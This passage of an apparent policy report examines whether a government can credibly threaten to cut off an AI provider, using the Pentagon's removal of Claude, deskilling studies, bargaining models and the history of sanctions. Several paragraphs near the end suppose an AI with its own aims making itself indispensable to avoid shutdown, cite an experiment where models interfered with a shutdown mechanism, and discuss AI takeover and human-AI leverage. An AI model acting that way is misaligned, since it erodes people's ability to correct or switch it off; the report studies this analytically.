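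The government imposed the sanction by withholding its own business from Anthropic. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, which was small compared with its other revenue. The military risked losing the only large language model publicly known to be running on its classified networks. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces kept using Claude in the war.

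According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had the same deadline for their work on defence contracts. Only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant an exemption. She would consider one only for a mission-critical activity with no workable alternative, and the unit asking had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. A list of the exemptions commanders requested would be a better guide to the Pentagon's dependence on Claude than a survey of how many people used it.

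A source close to Palantir, the data company that hosted Claude on secure networks, called replacing the model itself "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But staff also had to disconnect Claude from each program that used it, and the replacement needed security approval before anyone could use it on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office on classified systems took many months. She also worried that people who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes would keep looking for those and miss the new model's.

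Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, predicted that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, which the military uses to organise intelligence and find targets, because the platform's prompts and automated steps relied on Anthropic's coding tool. One official said staff were now doing some of Claude's work by hand, such as searching large datasets in Excel.

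The time the Pentagon took to make the change includes some deliberate delay as well as technical work. Some staff put off the change because they were still using Claude to build new automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the dispute would end before the deadline.

On 10 September, a week after the deadline, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, said "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 5 October, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

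But in a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished, people who had worked with the Pentagon on AI said the department had still been using Claude a week before that statement, for intelligence work and operations against Iran. Several also said that Claude was built into Maven and that analysts used it there. The report doesn't make clear whether they meant Maven as it was in late September, which would contradict Michael directly, or earlier in the year. If they meant the spring, Palantir could have replaced Claude in Maven by summer while other offices kept using it.

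Michael had an interest in making the change look easy, since he had led the negotiations that failed. Some of the BBC's sources were contractors, and contractors had complained about the order from the beginning. Kahn, who had no obvious stake in the answer, told the BBC that Claude was so deeply integrated into Maven that it would have been difficult to remove quickly. Neither side offers a figure that an outsider could check, and "90 percent" could mean 90 percent of programs, users or requests.

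The removal took 220 days, or a little over seven months, from the first order to the final statement. That is about a month longer than the Pentagon had planned, but far shorter than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had predicted. The department may have sped up its approvals, and Michael's team had money, priority and three large competitors eager for the business. Removing a model also does not require replacing everything it did. If an analyst now searches by hand in Excel, the removal is complete even though the work takes longer.

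There is no public estimate of what the change cost. Michael said that soldiers using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and that xAI's Grok was much faster than both. About half a year earlier, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models improved in between. A military that spent the summer installing a newer model might have ended up better off than it was in February, but worse off than if it had kept Claude and received Anthropic's updates.

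Another official told DefenseScoop that he could do in 20 minutes at home with Claude what took him four hours on government systems. He was mainly complaining about the government's own AI platform, which didn't let him build agents or connect a model to his inbox. He would have had that problem without any dispute with Anthropic, so the time difference is a poor measure of the loss.

According to MeriTalk, a judge in California ruled against the government's broader restrictions in August, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company. Until then, the staff who were putting off the switch had some reason to think the courts might restore Claude. Users have less reason to pay for a new system if they expect the old one back, so doubt about how long a cutoff will last can slow substitution.

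### Whether people forget how to do the work

The earlier estimate for a near-total cutoff assumed that people could return to the methods they used before AI. A 2025 study of Polish doctors by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, gives some reason to doubt that people would do as well with those methods as before.

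At the end of 2021, four clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Doctors then used it on some dates and worked without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

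If AI caused the fall, a clinic that lost the system would not return to 28.4 percent. Its doctors would miss about a fifth of the patients whose adenomas they would have found before they used AI. The loss from a cutoff would then be larger than the clinic's original gain from AI.

The study can't establish the cause, because the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random to the earlier or later period. Patients in the second period may have been healthier in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Critics also noted that the clinics did many more colonoscopies after the system arrived, nearly 1,400 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which they could correct much faster than a loss of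 skill. Budzyń and colleagues did not follow them long enough to find out.

A study of customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests the opposite. The agents had an AI assistant that suggested replies. According to Wu's summary, those who had used it for several months kept up their faster pace even when it went down, probably because they had learned good answers from it. Agents may learn something each time they read a suggested reply and decide whether to send it, whereas a doctor who waits for a box to appear on the screen may learn little about where to look.

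Some of the Korean volunteers had never had the skill. The junior developer called himself someone "who can't even catch a bug" and blamed copying code from the model without understanding it. All ten said that using language models had held back their skills, though people can't reliably judge what they would otherwise have learned. For the minister, a younger radiographer who trained with AI from the start is probably a bigger problem than an older one who is out of practice, because she may need training she never had rather than a few weeks to recover.

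### Losing one provider and losing all of them

How quickly people replaced a lost service depended heavily on whether somebody else had to approve the replacement. An Italian freelancer could get round the ban in an afternoon with a VPN. The Pentagon needed seven months, mostly for work that came after the new model was installed. Hospitals and banks are probably more like the Pentagon, since they too need approval and have built other software around the model. If the minister bans one company's model, her analysts could assume that almost nobody switches to another on the first day, but that many people who only use a chat window do so within a week. They should assume that hospitals and banks take months, unless a replacement is already approved.

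These estimates all depend on users having another model to switch to. The Pentagon moved to OpenAI, Google and xAI, and a developer could try Anthropic during an OpenAI failure. When the American government's order took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, customers still had an older Claude model. If every provider had stopped at once, the Pentagon would have had to rely on older software and more staff, and the experience of the official who searched data in Excel would have been typical.

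People who lost AI could also get help from others who still had it. An Italian firm could send work to a supplier in France. The Korean volunteers could ask classmates who were still using ChatGPT, and a professor who received a clumsy email could have a model tidy up the next one. In a national cutoff, the classmates and the professor would lose AI too, and they would also be short of time.

Only the Korean study took away every language model, and it covered ten people for four days. One of its volunteers said that when she wanted a second opinion, she would switch from ChatGPT to Grok before asking a person. Someone with that habit would barely notice an OpenAI outage but would be badly stuck if Grok stopped as well, so evidence from single outages may understate how much people depend on AI.

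Providers can also fail together, because they rent machines and network services from the same few companies. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. Of the failures in Wu's registry that affected developers and that the provider explained, 27 percent began with a cloud company. That figure comes from few cases, since 95 percent of status reports give no cause, but it supports the earlier warning about competitors that rent space in the same data centres.

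A country may get through dozens of single-provider outages a year with little harm. This would suggest that most people can wait a few hours or open a competitor's website. It wouldn't show that the country could manage without AI, though its officials may draw that conclusion.

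## Judging whether the threat will be believed

The minister's analysts can now roughly estimate what a cutoff would cost at home. Before deciding whether to obey her, the company will want to know whether she could accept that cost to punish it.

### Working backwards from the ultimatum

The dispute is a game with two steps. The company first decides whether to comply. If it refuses, the minister either carries out the cutoff or backs down.

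In this invented example, the company's conduct will do $30 billion of harm to the country unless it stops. A 60-day cutoff would prevent the harm but cost the country $2 billion a day, or $120 billion in total. The company would gain $15 billion by defying the minister and lose $100 billion in a cutoff. The table shows each side's gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with what would happen if the company complied.

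| What happens | The minister's country | The company |
|---|---|---|
| The company complies | 0 | 0 |
| It defies her and she backs down | −30 | +15 |
| It defies her and she cuts it off | −120 | −85 |

We can solve such a game by starting at the end, as Slantchev (2014) does with military crises in *National Security Strategy*. Once the company has defied her, the minister loses $30 billion if she backs down and $120 billion if she goes ahead, so she backs down. The company foresees this and defies her. It would lose far more in a cutoff than it gains by defiance, but that doesn't deter it because it doesn't expect the cutoff to happen.

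The minister will carry out the threat only if

sender cost < harm prevented + reputation saved

and the company will comply only if

chance of a cutoff × its loss > its gain from defiance

Reputation is the hardest of these to put a figure on. In the example it would have to be worth more than $90 billion. It would be worth $150 billion if five other AI companies were waiting to see what she did, and each would cause another $30 billion of harm if she backed down but none if she stood firm. But the other companies may not conclude that she would cut off AI again, particularly if they think a country that has just been through one cutoff would never accept another. Carrying out the threat could also damage her country's reputation as a safe place to build a data centre.

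A fallback changes the result more reliably. If the country had one that removed 80 percent of the loss, the cutoff would cost $24 billion, less than the $30 billion of harm. The minister would be willing to go ahead, so the company, expecting to lose $100 billion, would comply, and she would never have to use the fallback. If it removed only 70 percent of the loss, the cutoff would cost $36 billion and the threat would again not be credible. The fallback has to remove more than 75 percent of the loss, and since nobody can estimate these losses very precisely, the company might gamble that it removes less.

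The company has to know about the fallback. A secret fallback would let the minister carry out the cutoff, but it wouldn't stop the company from defying her first. Demonstrating the fallback has a drawback too. If hospitals spend a day working with a second supplier to prove that they can, the company learns which supplier it is and can try to outbid it.

Slantchev argues that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the sender more than the target. If the company's conduct would do $150 billion of harm, the minister would accept a cutoff that cost the economy $120 billion to prevent it, even though the company would lose only $100 billion.

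The threat also needs a deadline, because the minister wants the company to stop doing something it already does. Without one, the company can keep promising to look into the matter for as long as she accepts that answer. Slantchev contrasts this with a threat meant to prevent a new action, where the sender can wait.

### Leaving the cutoff partly to chance

Even if the minister has no fallback, she might be able to threaten to create a risk of a cutoff. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) worked out how in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, when the United States was threatening a nuclear war it plainly didn't want.

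One of his examples is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver can't credibly threaten to crash the car on purpose, since he would die too. But he can press the accelerator to the floor and refuse to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This makes an accidental crash more likely, and the hitchhiker can end the danger by giving in.

In the example of the minister, suppose parliament gives the decision to an independent tribunal. It meets every Friday, and at each meeting there is some chance that it will order the 60-day cutoff. The minister can't withdraw the case, which ends only when the company complies. The company doesn't take the threat seriously until after the first meeting.

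After that meeting, if the tribunal has not ordered a cutoff, the company has to decide whether to risk another. It keeps its $15 billion gain if it holds out, but may lose $100 billion. It will give in if the chance of a cutoff is above 15 percent, because 15 percent of $100 billion is $15 billion. (If a cutoff would also wipe out the gain, a chance of 13 percent is enough.)

The minister must be willing to face the risk on the first Friday. Either the tribunal orders the cutoff or the company gives in, and both outcomes end the harm. She therefore avoids $30 billion of harm for certain, in exchange for some chance of losing $120 billion. This is worthwhile if the chance is below 25 percent, because 25 percent of $120 billion is $30 billion. A risk between 15 and 25 percent can therefore work as a threat, even though the threat of a certain cutoff was not credible.

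The upper limit holds only if the company will eventually give in. Schelling also considers an opponent whom no threat can move. Suppose the company would believe in the tribunal from the start, so that a reasonable management would comply before the first Friday, but the minister suspects that this management may be too stubborn to comply at all. If she thinks there is a 50 percent chance of that, she can accept a risk of up to 33 percent. If she thinks the chance is more than about 69 percent, the highest risk she can accept falls below 15 percent, which is too low to sway even a reasonable management.

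To create the risk, the minister has to leave the decision at least partly to something outside her control. If she only says that she *may* cut the company off, she is admitting that the choice is still hers, and the company already knows what she would choose.

Governments do sometimes bind themselves in this way. Slantchev mentions trade rules that automatically impose a tariff if another country subsidizes its exports. He also discusses handing the decision to somebody less tempted to back down. An AI regulator with its own legal powers and no responsibility for hospitals might fit that role. But the company has to believe that the arrangement will last. If parliament can set up a tribunal in a week, it can abolish it just as quickly, and the company's lobbyists would press for that from the start.

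Even a tribunal that nobody can stop has to carry the right amount of risk, and past attempts to judge such risks haven't been encouraging. *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) studies the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy used a naval blockade to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. It calls brinkmanship "a deliberate and controlled loss of control." On the day the blockade began, Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 percent. Others say he later put it at between a third and a half. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors thought it was between one in a thousand and one in a hundred.

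Ellsberg later decided that the higher figures were right. He hadn't known how much the leaders were losing control of events. On 27 October, for example, the crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo. The rules required three officers to agree, and only two did. If people in the same government can differ by a factor of a hundred in their estimates of a risk, the minister has little hope of keeping one between 15 and 25 percent. At 5 percent the company would ignore it, and at 50 percent she would be risking an average loss of $60 billion to prevent $30 billion of harm.

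Slantchev's own example suggests that the method helps only in a narrow range of cases. He imagines a state deciding whether to resist an attacker who may be too determined to back down. If resisting means certain war, the state should resist as long as it thinks the chance of facing such an attacker is below 80 percent. Leaving war partly to chance raises that figure only to 83 percent. The gain would differ with other numbers, but he expects it to be modest.

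AI services can be cut off in part, so threatening a partial cutoff is usually a better option for the minister than threatening a chance of a full one. Schelling points out that attaching a probability to a threat is a way to shrink one that is hard to divide, such as nuclear war.

In the earlier example, with a spending share of 5 percent and an elasticity of 0.1, losing half of all AI services cost 30.5 percent of output, and losing a tenth cost 0.8 percent. A one-in-five chance of losing half would therefore cost 6.1 percent on average. If one company supplied all those services, that risk would cost it a tenth of its sales on average, the same share it would lose from a certain cut of a tenth. The certain cut puts about the same pressure on the company for roughly an eighth of the cost to the domestic economy.

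She can also repeat it. Slantchev describes a strategy of limited retaliation, in which the sender destroys a little of what the target values and threatens to destroy more. This works because a company that has lost a tenth of its sales can still save the rest by complying. A company that has lost everything may see little reason to cooperate. But small steps also give the company time to prepare for larger ones.

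### Harm large enough to justify the cost

Whether cutting off an AI system is worth the cost depends on how much harm it would prevent. In the example, $120 billion was too much to pay to prevent $30 billion of harm. It would be worth paying if the system had a one-in-ten chance of doing $2 trillion of damage, since the expected harm would then be $200 billion. Writers who fear that dependence will make the off switch unusable tend to assume that the cost of using it will exceed any harm it could prevent.

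*Conflicts that leave something to chance* makes a similar exception for nuclear weapons, claiming that no state would intentionally launch a strategic nuclear strike on an opponent able to strike back unless it faced an existential threat. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to threaten sabotage against a rival's AI project because a rival that gained control of overwhelmingly powerful AI, or lost control of it, could endanger their survival. But even a badly frightened government can hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

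For the threat to be believed, the company only has to think that the minister considers its system dangerous, whether or not it agrees. But the company knows she has a reason to exaggerate the danger. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, the two sides gave very different accounts of how serious the flaw was. She can show that her fear is real by first removing the system from her own ministry, even though this would disrupt some of its work. A minister who was bluffing would be less willing to do that.

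The exception doesn't help the minister in an ordinary dispute such as the one over bank records, and great fear can also make the company less willing to comply. It will comply only if it expects her to leave the system running afterwards. If she thinks the system might cause a catastrophe, she may want to switch it off whatever the company does, so the company would have little reason to believe her promise to leave it running, even though it believes her threat. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) describes the same problem between people and a very capable AI system. People may be unable to commit to continued cooperation if they come to see the system as more dangerous, and the system may be unable to prove that it won't exploit an opportunity to take over.

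### When each side needs the other

The company also depends on the country for customers, and perhaps for electricity and data centres, which is why it has $100 billion to lose from a cutoff. But it could threaten to suspend service to the hospitals itself if the minister keeps pressing. She would then have to judge whether it would give up the revenue.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a simple bargaining model to test the hope that mutual dependence will keep relations between people and AI good for both. People and AI divide one unit of resources. The AI works at full capacity only if people get enough to maintain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction i, which measures its independence. At i = 0 it can do nothing without people, and at i = 1 it doesn't need them.

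Suppose the AI's goals give no weight to people's welfare. Mohseni shows that there is a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

i < 1 − m

where m is the share people must get, both to be as well off as they were before AI and to keep their side of the economy working. If m is 0.3, the AI keeps 70 percent of the resources under a deal and uses them at full productivity. Alone, it would have everything but work at productivity i. It gains from the deal only while i is below 0.7, so the deal can fail long before the AI is fully independent.

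In the model, people also have leverage from the damage they could do if bargaining fails, for example by cutting off the AI's supplies. If the AI is fully independent and people need 30 percent of the resources to live as well as before, they can get that share only if they could destroy more than 30 percent of what the AI would produce. A threat to cut off supplies therefore matters most when the AI no longer needs people for anything else. But the threat is also likely to be weaker by then, because the AI may have its own power stations.

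Mohseni's model assumes, without proving, that human leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable. It also assumes that people will carry out their threat if bargaining fails, which the company doubts the minister would do. AI companies currently need chips, electricity and paying customers, but the minister's problem is that her country needs the companies too.

Potapov expects a far-sighted AI system to cooperate while it depends on people and to reduce that dependence gradually, in his scenario by building industry in space. A company can reduce its dependence in more ordinary ways. If it moves a third of its data centres abroad, its loss from a cutoff may fall from $100 billion to perhaps $60 billion, while the country remains no less dependent on the company.

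### When rival systems can take over

Competition is the other common answer to fears about dependence. If rival systems can take over, they are the fallback that reduced the cost of the cutoff from $120 billion to $24 billion. Rival companies usually have good reason to help, as three of them did when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.

Having rivals ready to take over makes the threat credible only if they don't fail when the minister needs them. Suppose there are three, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail is then one in a thousand, and the threat is credible. But if there is also a 7 percent chance of an event that stops them all, such as a fault at a cloud company they share, the chance that she has no fallback rises to about 7 percent. The cutoff costs $24 billion if a rival can take over and $120 billion if none can,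 so on average it now costs nearly $31 billion. That is more than the harm it would prevent, so the threat is no longer credible.

Many AI systems rely on the same infrastructure and models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), three companies controlled 67 percent of cloud computing. The report also warns that a security flaw in a dominant model could expose many financial institutions and government agencies at once. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which examines how British regulators treat such risks, notes that a single firm cannot see a dependency shared across its industry or remove it through its own precautions. A bank and a hospital may choose different backup suppliers without knowing that both suppliers rent the same machines. If the minister disconnects those machines, she cuts off both backups at once.

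A shared fault in the models can also rule out the rivals, even if their machines are working perfectly. Suppose she bans a model because it reads bank records without permission, and tests then show that its rivals do the same, perhaps because the companies trained them in similar ways. If she applies her rule consistently, she has to ban the rivals too, leaving the banks with no substitute, and the cost goes back towards $120 billion. The American government might have faced this difficulty in June 2026 if it had accepted Anthropic's claim that a competitor's model could find the same vulnerabilities.

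The rivals might also refuse to help. Companies could agree not to take customers from a supplier under threat, hoping for the same protection when their turn comes. But each would be tempted to break the agreement, because the first to do so would win the customers, and many countries' competition laws forbid such agreements. Rival AI systems with their own aims might be harder to divide if each expected to be switched off next. Mohseni treats all AI systems as one party to the bargain in most of his results. If he is right to do so, the minister has no rivals to turn to, but if the systems pursue separate aims or do what their customers ask, she could still turn to one.

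### Who would stop the minister

So far the minister has acted as if the decision were hers alone, but her colleagues may block a cutoff even if it is worth its cost to the country. With the fallback in place, the cutoff costs $24 billion and prevents $30 billion of harm. Suppose that hospitals and banks bear most of the cost, while the benefit is spread over 40 million people at $750 each. The hospitals and banks know exactly what they would lose and have lawyers and lobbyists to oppose the cutoff, while few people will campaign for a $750 benefit they can't identify.

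Customers can go to court, as Legion LegalTech did when it lost access to Claude Fable 5. Investors can object even if they have never used the product. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) attributes roughly three-quarters of the returns since ChatGPT's launch on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, to the leading AI-related companies. A cutoff that caused the stock market to fall would therefore affect pension savers. Within the government, the health ministry would speak for hospitals, the finance ministry would worry about tax revenue, and the defence ministry might itself be a customer.

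Dixit and colleagues argue that each side in the missile crisis was a coalition whose members had different aims and information and didn't always follow orders. The company will look for similar divisions in the minister's government. If the health minister tells a newspaper that a cutoff is unthinkable, the company can discount the threat even if her colleague sounds determined.

A threat to cut off AI is more believable when the procedure excludes other ministries, because fewer people can veto the cutoff. The Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 had this advantage, but the lack of wider review can also make a bad cutoff more likely.

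Governments struggle to convince large banks that they would let a reckless one fail, because everyone knows what its failure would do to depositors and borrowers. Banks that expect a rescue can take more risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* applies this to AI, arguing that a government cannot credibly rule out rescuing a critical sector. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) names two conditions for such a rescue. The disaster must be large enough to trigger an emergency response, and the government must think the AI industry too important to the economy or national security to let it fail.

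An AI company may be even better protected than a bank, because a government can spare it from a cutoff simply by not acting, whereas rescuing a bank means finding money, often in public and against furious opposition.

After the 2008 financial crisis, many countries gave regulators powers to take over a failing bank and make its shareholders bear losses while customers kept using their accounts. A minister with similar powers over an AI company could remove its managers and keep the model running. This would punish the owners with much less harm to the hospitals, though it would not help if the model itself were the danger.

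Regulators also try to prevent banks from becoming so important. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes international rules that sort banks into five groups by their importance to the financial system and require those in higher groups to hold more capital. Regulators keep the top group empty to discourage banks from growing into it. The paper suggests that AI companies could likewise face heavier obligations as more of society came to depend on them.

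Domestic opposition to a cutoff can change quickly after an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that a disaster might bring a regulatory backlash instead of a rescue, and that as one becomes more likely, the other becomes less likely. Before a disaster, it is easier to identify the people a cutoff would hurt than the people it would protect. Afterwards, the disaster's victims can be identified too. If an AI system shut down a city's water supply, a threat that nobody believed a month earlier may become believable.

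### What the company gains from being needed

The company can also raise the cost of a cutoff to the minister's country. With a fallback that removes 80 percent of the loss, the cutoff costs the country $24 billion, and the company has to comply and give up its $15 billion gain. But suppose the company offers hospitals and banks $5 billion in discounts to drop their second supplier, and enough of them accept that the fallback removes only 70 percent of the loss. The cutoff then costs $36 billion, the minister backs down, and the company keeps $10 billion after paying for the discounts.

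Each hospital may be acting sensibly when it accepts, because it saves money and its own decision hardly affects whether the minister's threat is credible. But the country loses $30 billion when she backs down.

Much of customers' dependence comes from ordinary business practices. Companies give discounts for exclusive contracts, design their own products to work best together, and encourage customers to rely on them for more tasks. An AI company could do all this without thinking about cutoffs, so the minister would find it hard to prove a motive. She can still measure the effect by asking each year what a cutoff would cost and how many customers have a second supplier.

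An AI system with aims of its own could have a similar incentive. If it would achieve more by continuing to run, it might recommend itself for more tasks, advise a hospital to cancel its backup contract, or write software that only it could easily maintain. A system could do this without being hostile to people, but it would need to have aims that extend beyond its current task, connect those aims with staying switched on, and have enough influence over its users to act on them.

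There is reason to be cautious about these assumptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that both informal and mathematical arguments for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence. Potapov cites an experiment in which some leading models occasionally interfered with a shutdown mechanism before they had finished a task, but the settings were simple, and interfering with a switch is very different from planning for years to make a country dependent. The minister's analysts can recognise dependence without settling whether a model intended it. If nobody at the hospital can follow the software that the model wrote, the hospital will struggle without the model, whatever the reason the software was written that way.

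Growing dependence can also push the minister to act early. Suppose she expects a cutoff to cost $24 billion this year and $36 billion next year, because the hospitals are letting their second contracts lapse. The company may promise to behave just as well when she can no longer afford to punish it. Mohseni draws on theories of war to explain why such promises fail. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the weakening party may prefer to fight while it still can. The minister might cut the company off this year over a dispute she would otherwise have settled by negotiation.

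A company that expects this has a reason to keep its customers less dependent on it. If it helps the hospitals maintain a second supplier, it will be less protected from a cutoff next year, but the minister will have less reason to order one now.

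## What past senders did when the costs came home

In the invented dispute, the minister backed down because a cutoff would have cost her country more than the harm it prevented. Real governments don't always weigh their losses this way. Thomas Jefferson kept up an embargo to put pressure on Britain for more than a year, though it cost the United States about a twentieth of its output. Other governments have dropped sanctions that cost them far less.

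### The statistical record

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues studied 174 cases between 1914 and 2000 in which governments imposed or threatened sanctions. They judged that sanctions contributed to success in about a third. They also scored the effect on each sender, the government behind the sanctions, from 1 to 4, where 1 is a gain (for example, from aid it stopped paying), 2 is little effect, 3 is a modest loss and 4 is a major loss. The average score was 1.9 in the successes and 2.0 in the failures.

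The difference is negligible, but an average of about 2 also means that the sanctions did little harm to most of the senders. In the last 15 years of the century, the median sender's economy was 453 times the size of the target's. Few of these senders were in the position of a minister who would be switching off her own hospitals' software.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a larger collection, TIES, of 1,412 cases, including many trade disputes and 567 cases that never went beyond a threat. The success rate is 27 percent if only a concession by the target counts as success and every unknown outcome counts as a failure, but 56 percent if negotiated settlements also count as success and cases with unknown outcomes are left out.

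Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, used an earlier version of TIES to test 18 factors that might explain success, including whether the cost to the sender was major or severe. Because results often depend on which factors are tested together, they ran all 262,143 possible combinations. A heavy cost to the target was associated with success every time they included it. A heavy cost to the sender was associated with success about half the time and with failure the other half, usually too weakly to distinguish from chance. They conclude that the sender's cost has no systematic effect.

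This doesn't show that the minister's own losses are unimportant. These collections include only sanctions that somebody imposed or at least threatened, so they miss any that a government ruled out earlier because of the losses it expected.

### Threats that nobody makes

Suppose a government gets into 200 disputes. In 100 of them a cutoff would cost it little, so it makes a threat each time, and 40 targets give in. In the other 100 a cutoff would cost it a lot. It makes no threat in 90 of those because it expects nobody to believe it. In the remaining ten it is frightened enough to go through with a cutoff, so it makes the threat, and four targets give in. A researcher who collects the 110 threats will find that 40 percent succeeded whether the cost was high or low, but will miss the 90 threats that the high cost prevented.

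Studies that look only at imposed sanctions can also miss the most believable threats. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has a reason to concede before they start. Most successful coercion should therefore end at the threat stage, leaving these studies with the stubborn targets.

The TIES figures partly support Drezner. If settlements count as successes, 262 of the 576 successes, or 45 percent, came before the sender imposed any sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues include only 11 cases that ended with a threat, of which nine succeeded. They regard the nine as easy victories over targets that were probably inclined to change course anyway.

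Senders also consider future disputes. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) uses a simple game-theoretic model to show that a government that expects frequent conflict with a target is more willing to sanction it. But a target that expects more conflict has a reason to resist, because conceding now could weaken it in the next dispute. If governments accept heavy losses mainly when sanctioning enemies, and enemies seldom concede, then sanctions that hurt the sender badly will tend to fail, even when the sender's losses didn't cause the failure.

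Neither collection shows whether a particular sender gave up because of its own losses. Individual cases are better evidence for that.

### Jefferson's embargo, 1807 to 1809

During Britain's war with Napoleon, the British navy stopped American ships, confiscated cargo and forced sailors into its service. In December 1807, at President Jefferson's request, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports. Jefferson wanted to keep the ships safe and to hurt Britain enough that it would change its policy.

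Exports of American goods fell from $49 million to $9 million in a year. Farmers could no longer sell abroad, and by June 1808 the prices of cotton, flour, tobacco and rice had fallen by about 27 percent on average. Import prices eventually rose by about a third. Customs revenue, which provided most of the federal government's income, fell by more than half.

*The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin 2005) estimates that the embargo cost about 5 percent of a year's national output. Irwin's 2001 draft put the cost at 8 percent, so the figure is still rough two centuries later. The formula given earlier produces a loss of about 5 percent if an economy loses half of its AI services and those services have a 5 percent share of spending and an elasticity of 0.5.

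An elected government therefore accepted a loss of this size for 14 months. Most Americans lived on farms and could feed themselves without foreign trade, which may have helped. A country would have less to fall back on if its banks and hospitals lost the software they run on.

Merchants mostly obeyed the embargo until late 1808. By then many people expected Congress to repeal it, and some ships sailed illegally. Opposition was strongest in New England, which depended on shipping. Congress repealed the embargo in March 1809, though Britain was still stopping American ships.

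Irwin thinks both the cost and the lack of results persuaded Congress to repeal the embargo. The two are hard to separate, because Americans might have put up with the loss longer if Britain had shown any sign of yielding. The expectation of repeal also weakened the embargo. In 2026, some Pentagon staff likewise put off replacing Claude because they hoped the dispute would end soon.

### The grain embargo of 1980

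Eight days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter suspended the sale of about 18 million tons of grain and other farm goods to the Soviet Union. He still allowed the 8 million tons a year that the United States had promised under an existing agreement.

Carter expected farmers to object. The day he suspended grain sales to the Soviet Union, he also ordered the agriculture secretary to protect them, according to a chronology by Cochrane, an agricultural economist at the University of Minnesota. *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting the Impact of the Soviet Grain* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how the department took grain off the market, partly by offering farmers larger loans against their wheat and corn. The department spent about $2.2 billion to make up for the disrupted sales, according to Agri-Pulse, a farming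 news service.

The Soviet Union bought grain from Argentina and other countries instead. *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture*, by the agriculture department's Economic Research Service, finds that the embargo changed who sold to whom but barely changed the total volume of American trade. It also finds that the protective measures more than offset the immediate effect on farmers. An economist quoted by Agri-Pulse thinks the embargo probably helped farmers in the medium term.

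Many farmers hated the grain embargo, even though it cost the American economy as a whole little. Ronald Reagan promised during his election campaign to end it, and he lifted it on 24 April 1981, according to farmdoc daily's *U.S. Corn, Soybean, Wheat Exports and USSR Grain Embargo*. The embargo had lasted less than 16 months, and Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

A minister who compensates hospitals for a cutoff may reduce their losses without winning their support. Farmers could see that the price of wheat fell after the embargo, but not how much further it would have fallen without government purchases. Some people also blamed embargoes for the farm crisis later in the 1980s, though the Economic Research Service considers recession, high interest rates and the value of the dollar more likely causes.

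The backlash limited what later presidents could do. In 1985, Congress passed a law under which an embargo that covers only farm goods expires after 60 days unless Congress extends it. In 1994, it passed a law that instead required sanctions on countries that tested nuclear weapons, and those sanctions covered farm exports. When Pakistan tested a weapon in 1998, American farmers stood to lose large grain sales while prices were already low, and Congress quickly gave the president power to waive the sanctions. Parliament might abolish the minister's tribunal just as quickly once its decisions cost somebody money.

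### Western sanctions on Russia after 2014

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States, the EU and other Western governments restricted lending to Russian state banks and sales of arms and oil equipment. Russia responded by banning many Western foods.

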